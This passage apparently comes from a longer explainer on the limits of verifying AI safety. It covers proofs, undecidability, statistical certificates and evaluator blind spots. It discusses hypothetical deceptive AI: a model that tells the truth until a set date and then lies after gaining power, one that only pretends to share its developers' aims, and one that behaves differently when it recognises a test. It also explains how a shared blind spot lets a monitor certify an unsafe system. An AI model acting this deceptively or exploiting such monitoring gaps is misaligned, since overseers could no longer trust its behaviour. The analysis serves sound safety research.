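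But the theorem is about a method that works for every policy, including those built to be hard to check. A developer needs a proof for only one system and can design it to make the proof easy. With the masks and shields in the previous section, for example, engineers check the small program around the model instead of the model itself. Yao lists systems that are safe by construction as one way forward.

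Yao also claims that allowing a small error rate doesn't help, but the theorem covers only error rates below the smallest nonzero rate a policy can have. With m yes-or-no inputs, all combinations equally likely, that smallest rate is 2^−m. One error in a billion is below this only if m is 29 or less, and a computer can then try every combination, at most 540 million. For larger systems, the theorem doesn't apply to that error rate, and by the 3/n rule, about three billion random tests without an error would support the claim that a system's error rate is no higher. Such tests don't protect against an opponent who searches for the bad input, but Yao's conclusion that one error in a billion is intractable for any sufficiently complex system doesn't follow from the theorem.

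Another theorem in the paper states that safe policies make up exactly 0% of the policies a common type of network can represent. Its proof shows only that the boundary between safe and unsafe policies takes up no space. The safe side can still take up space, because a network that stays well within the limit on every input remains safe after small changes to its parameters. In Yao's own experiment with 50,000 random policies of a simpler type, safe policies were rare, but about 186 (0.372%) met the safety threshold, and none would be expected if the share were zero.

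Yao's policies give one output for each input, so the difficulty arises even for deterministic systems. Removing the random draw from a language model would therefore not make it easier to check.

### Questions that no program can settle

There are questions about programs that no general method can answer, however slow. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can tell, for every program, whether that program will eventually stop. Rice's theorem, from 1953, extends this to every question about what a program computes, except those with the same answer for all programs.

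For any program P, we can write a new one that runs P and then deletes the shop's orders. The new program does harm only if P stops. A program that could always detect harm could therefore also always detect whether a program stops, which Turing proved impossible. According to Großmann, Alfonseca and colleagues used a similar argument in 2021 to show that no program can always decide whether a sufficiently powerful AI will cause harm. Großmann also cites a 2026 result by Agarwal that checking alignment is undecidable for architectures that can run any program, and very hard but decidable for simpler networks.

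These results don't cover every system. A language model with a fixed limit on the length of its input and output always stops, and it has finitely many possible inputs, so someone could in principle check them all, though there are far too many in practice. This isn't true of an agent that can keep running and store unlimited notes. Melo and colleagues argued in 2025 that designers should therefore build AI systems from parts with proven properties and require every system to reach a final state after a finite number of steps. Such a limit makes checking possible in principle, but checking can still take an impractical amount of computation, and a system can do harm before it stops.

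Another option is a checker that rejects every program it can't prove safe. Rice's theorem rules out a checker that is right about every program, but not one that rejects some safe programs. The compiler for the programming language Rust works this way. It rejects any program that it can't show to be free of certain memory errors, including some that are free of them. A similar checker for an AI agent would block some harmless actions, which is the first of Bengio and colleagues' open problems.

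Turing and Rice were writing about deterministic programs, so making a system deterministic doesn't answer the question of whether it will ever produce a bad output. Choosing some of its steps at random doesn't make that question easier.

### Rules that agree until they don't

In the opinion article *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals*, the philosopher Marcus Arvan (2025) argues that testing can never show that a language model is aligned. Arvan compares two rules that a model might learn. One is to tell humans the truth, and the other is to tell them the truth until the model gains power over humanity at midnight on 1 January 2026, and then to lie. Every test result from before that date fits both rules. The date has passed, but the same argument works for any later date, so infinitely many bad rules always fit the tests. Arvan concludes that society will have to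 manage AI as it manages people, by rewarding good behaviour and deterring bad.

By the same reasoning, gravity might stop working next year. People dismiss that possibility because the rule without a date is simpler, and they can reason about AI in a similar way. Suppose each binary digit needed to write a rule down halves its weight. If the clause about power and lying takes 20 digits, and the date takes additional digits, then the time-limited rules for all possible dates together weigh at most 2^−20 as much as the plain rule, or about one in a million.

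Further tests before the date don't change this ratio, since both kinds of rule predict the results equally well. The ratio therefore depends on whether training favours simple rules and whether the honest rule is the simplest one. The rule *say whatever testers approve of* is also short and contains no date, but it matches honesty only where testers can check the answer. A model may also recognise a test and behave differently, whereas gravity acts the same whether or not a physicist is measuring it.

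Counting the bad rules does not show whether training is likely to produce one. *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* criticises a similar argument by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. Carlsmith suggested that training is likely to produce an AI that only pretends to share its developers' aims, because far more goals lead to pretending than to sincerity. The critics reply that the same reasoning would predict that trained networks fail on new examples, because far more of the functions that fit the training examples fail on new ones than succeed. In practice, trained networks often succeed. This shows that training favours some kinds of solution, but it does not show that sincerity is one of them.

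Arvan's argument is strongest against behavioural tests used alone. In 1994 Intel spent $475 million to replace processors that sometimes made division errors. No one could test every pair of numbers, but the company then turned to mathematical proofs about its designs. Nobody can yet analyse a language model in this way. A verifier that checks every action offers partial protection, because a model that changes its behaviour at midnight still needs approval for each action after that.

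Both of Arvan's rules are deterministic. A system that follows the second rule gives the same answers every time someone repeats a test before the date.

### Certificates from samples

Because proofs are hard to obtain, some researchers aim for a statistical certificate that a failure rate is below a limit, with a given confidence. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) recommends this for regulating AI because it works on large systems without access to their internals, but acknowledges that the result depends on how well the samples represent real use.

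*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) replaces a proof that tampering can't change a classifier's answer with a check that takes less computation. The check limits how often, on average, the system approves an input whose answer someone has changed. If the limit is 1%, at most about 100 of every 10,000 inputs will be wrongly approved, but all 100 could be of the same kind. Developers must set the check using data left out of training, because a system usually does better on examples it has already seen.

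*Alignment via Generalization* (2026) considers systems that must meet many requirements, each measured by a proxy, a test that stands in for what people want. The tester draws proxies at random, runs fresh examples for each, and accepts the system only if it passes them all. With high probability, a system that passes will badly violate only a small share of the requirements. Halving that share doubles the number of examples needed, and halving the size of violation that counts as bad quadruples it. The result holds only if the draws are independent.

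*Towards Statistical Verification for Trustworthy AI* warns that proxy data, such as a learned evaluator's verdicts on another AI, can introduce dependencies that break the assumptions behind a certificate. A system may then appear certified while violating its safety limits. The paper also derives conditions under which a valid certificate is possible again.

An invented example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose a system fails in 1% of runs, and a tester will certify it only if an evaluator finds no failures in 3,000 runs. If the evaluator misses each failure independently with a probability of 30%, the system has less than a one in a billion chance of passing. But suppose the evaluator was trained on the same feedback as the system, and there is a 30% chance that it misses every failure of this type. The system then has a 30% chance of passing, although the certificate is supposed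 to have at most a 5% chance of being wrong. Running three million tests would not help, because an evaluator with this blind spot would miss the failures in all of them. The blind spot is a systematic failure, so it would remain even if the system and the evaluator were both fully deterministic. As with a filter, someone has to check a sample of outputs without the evaluator's help.
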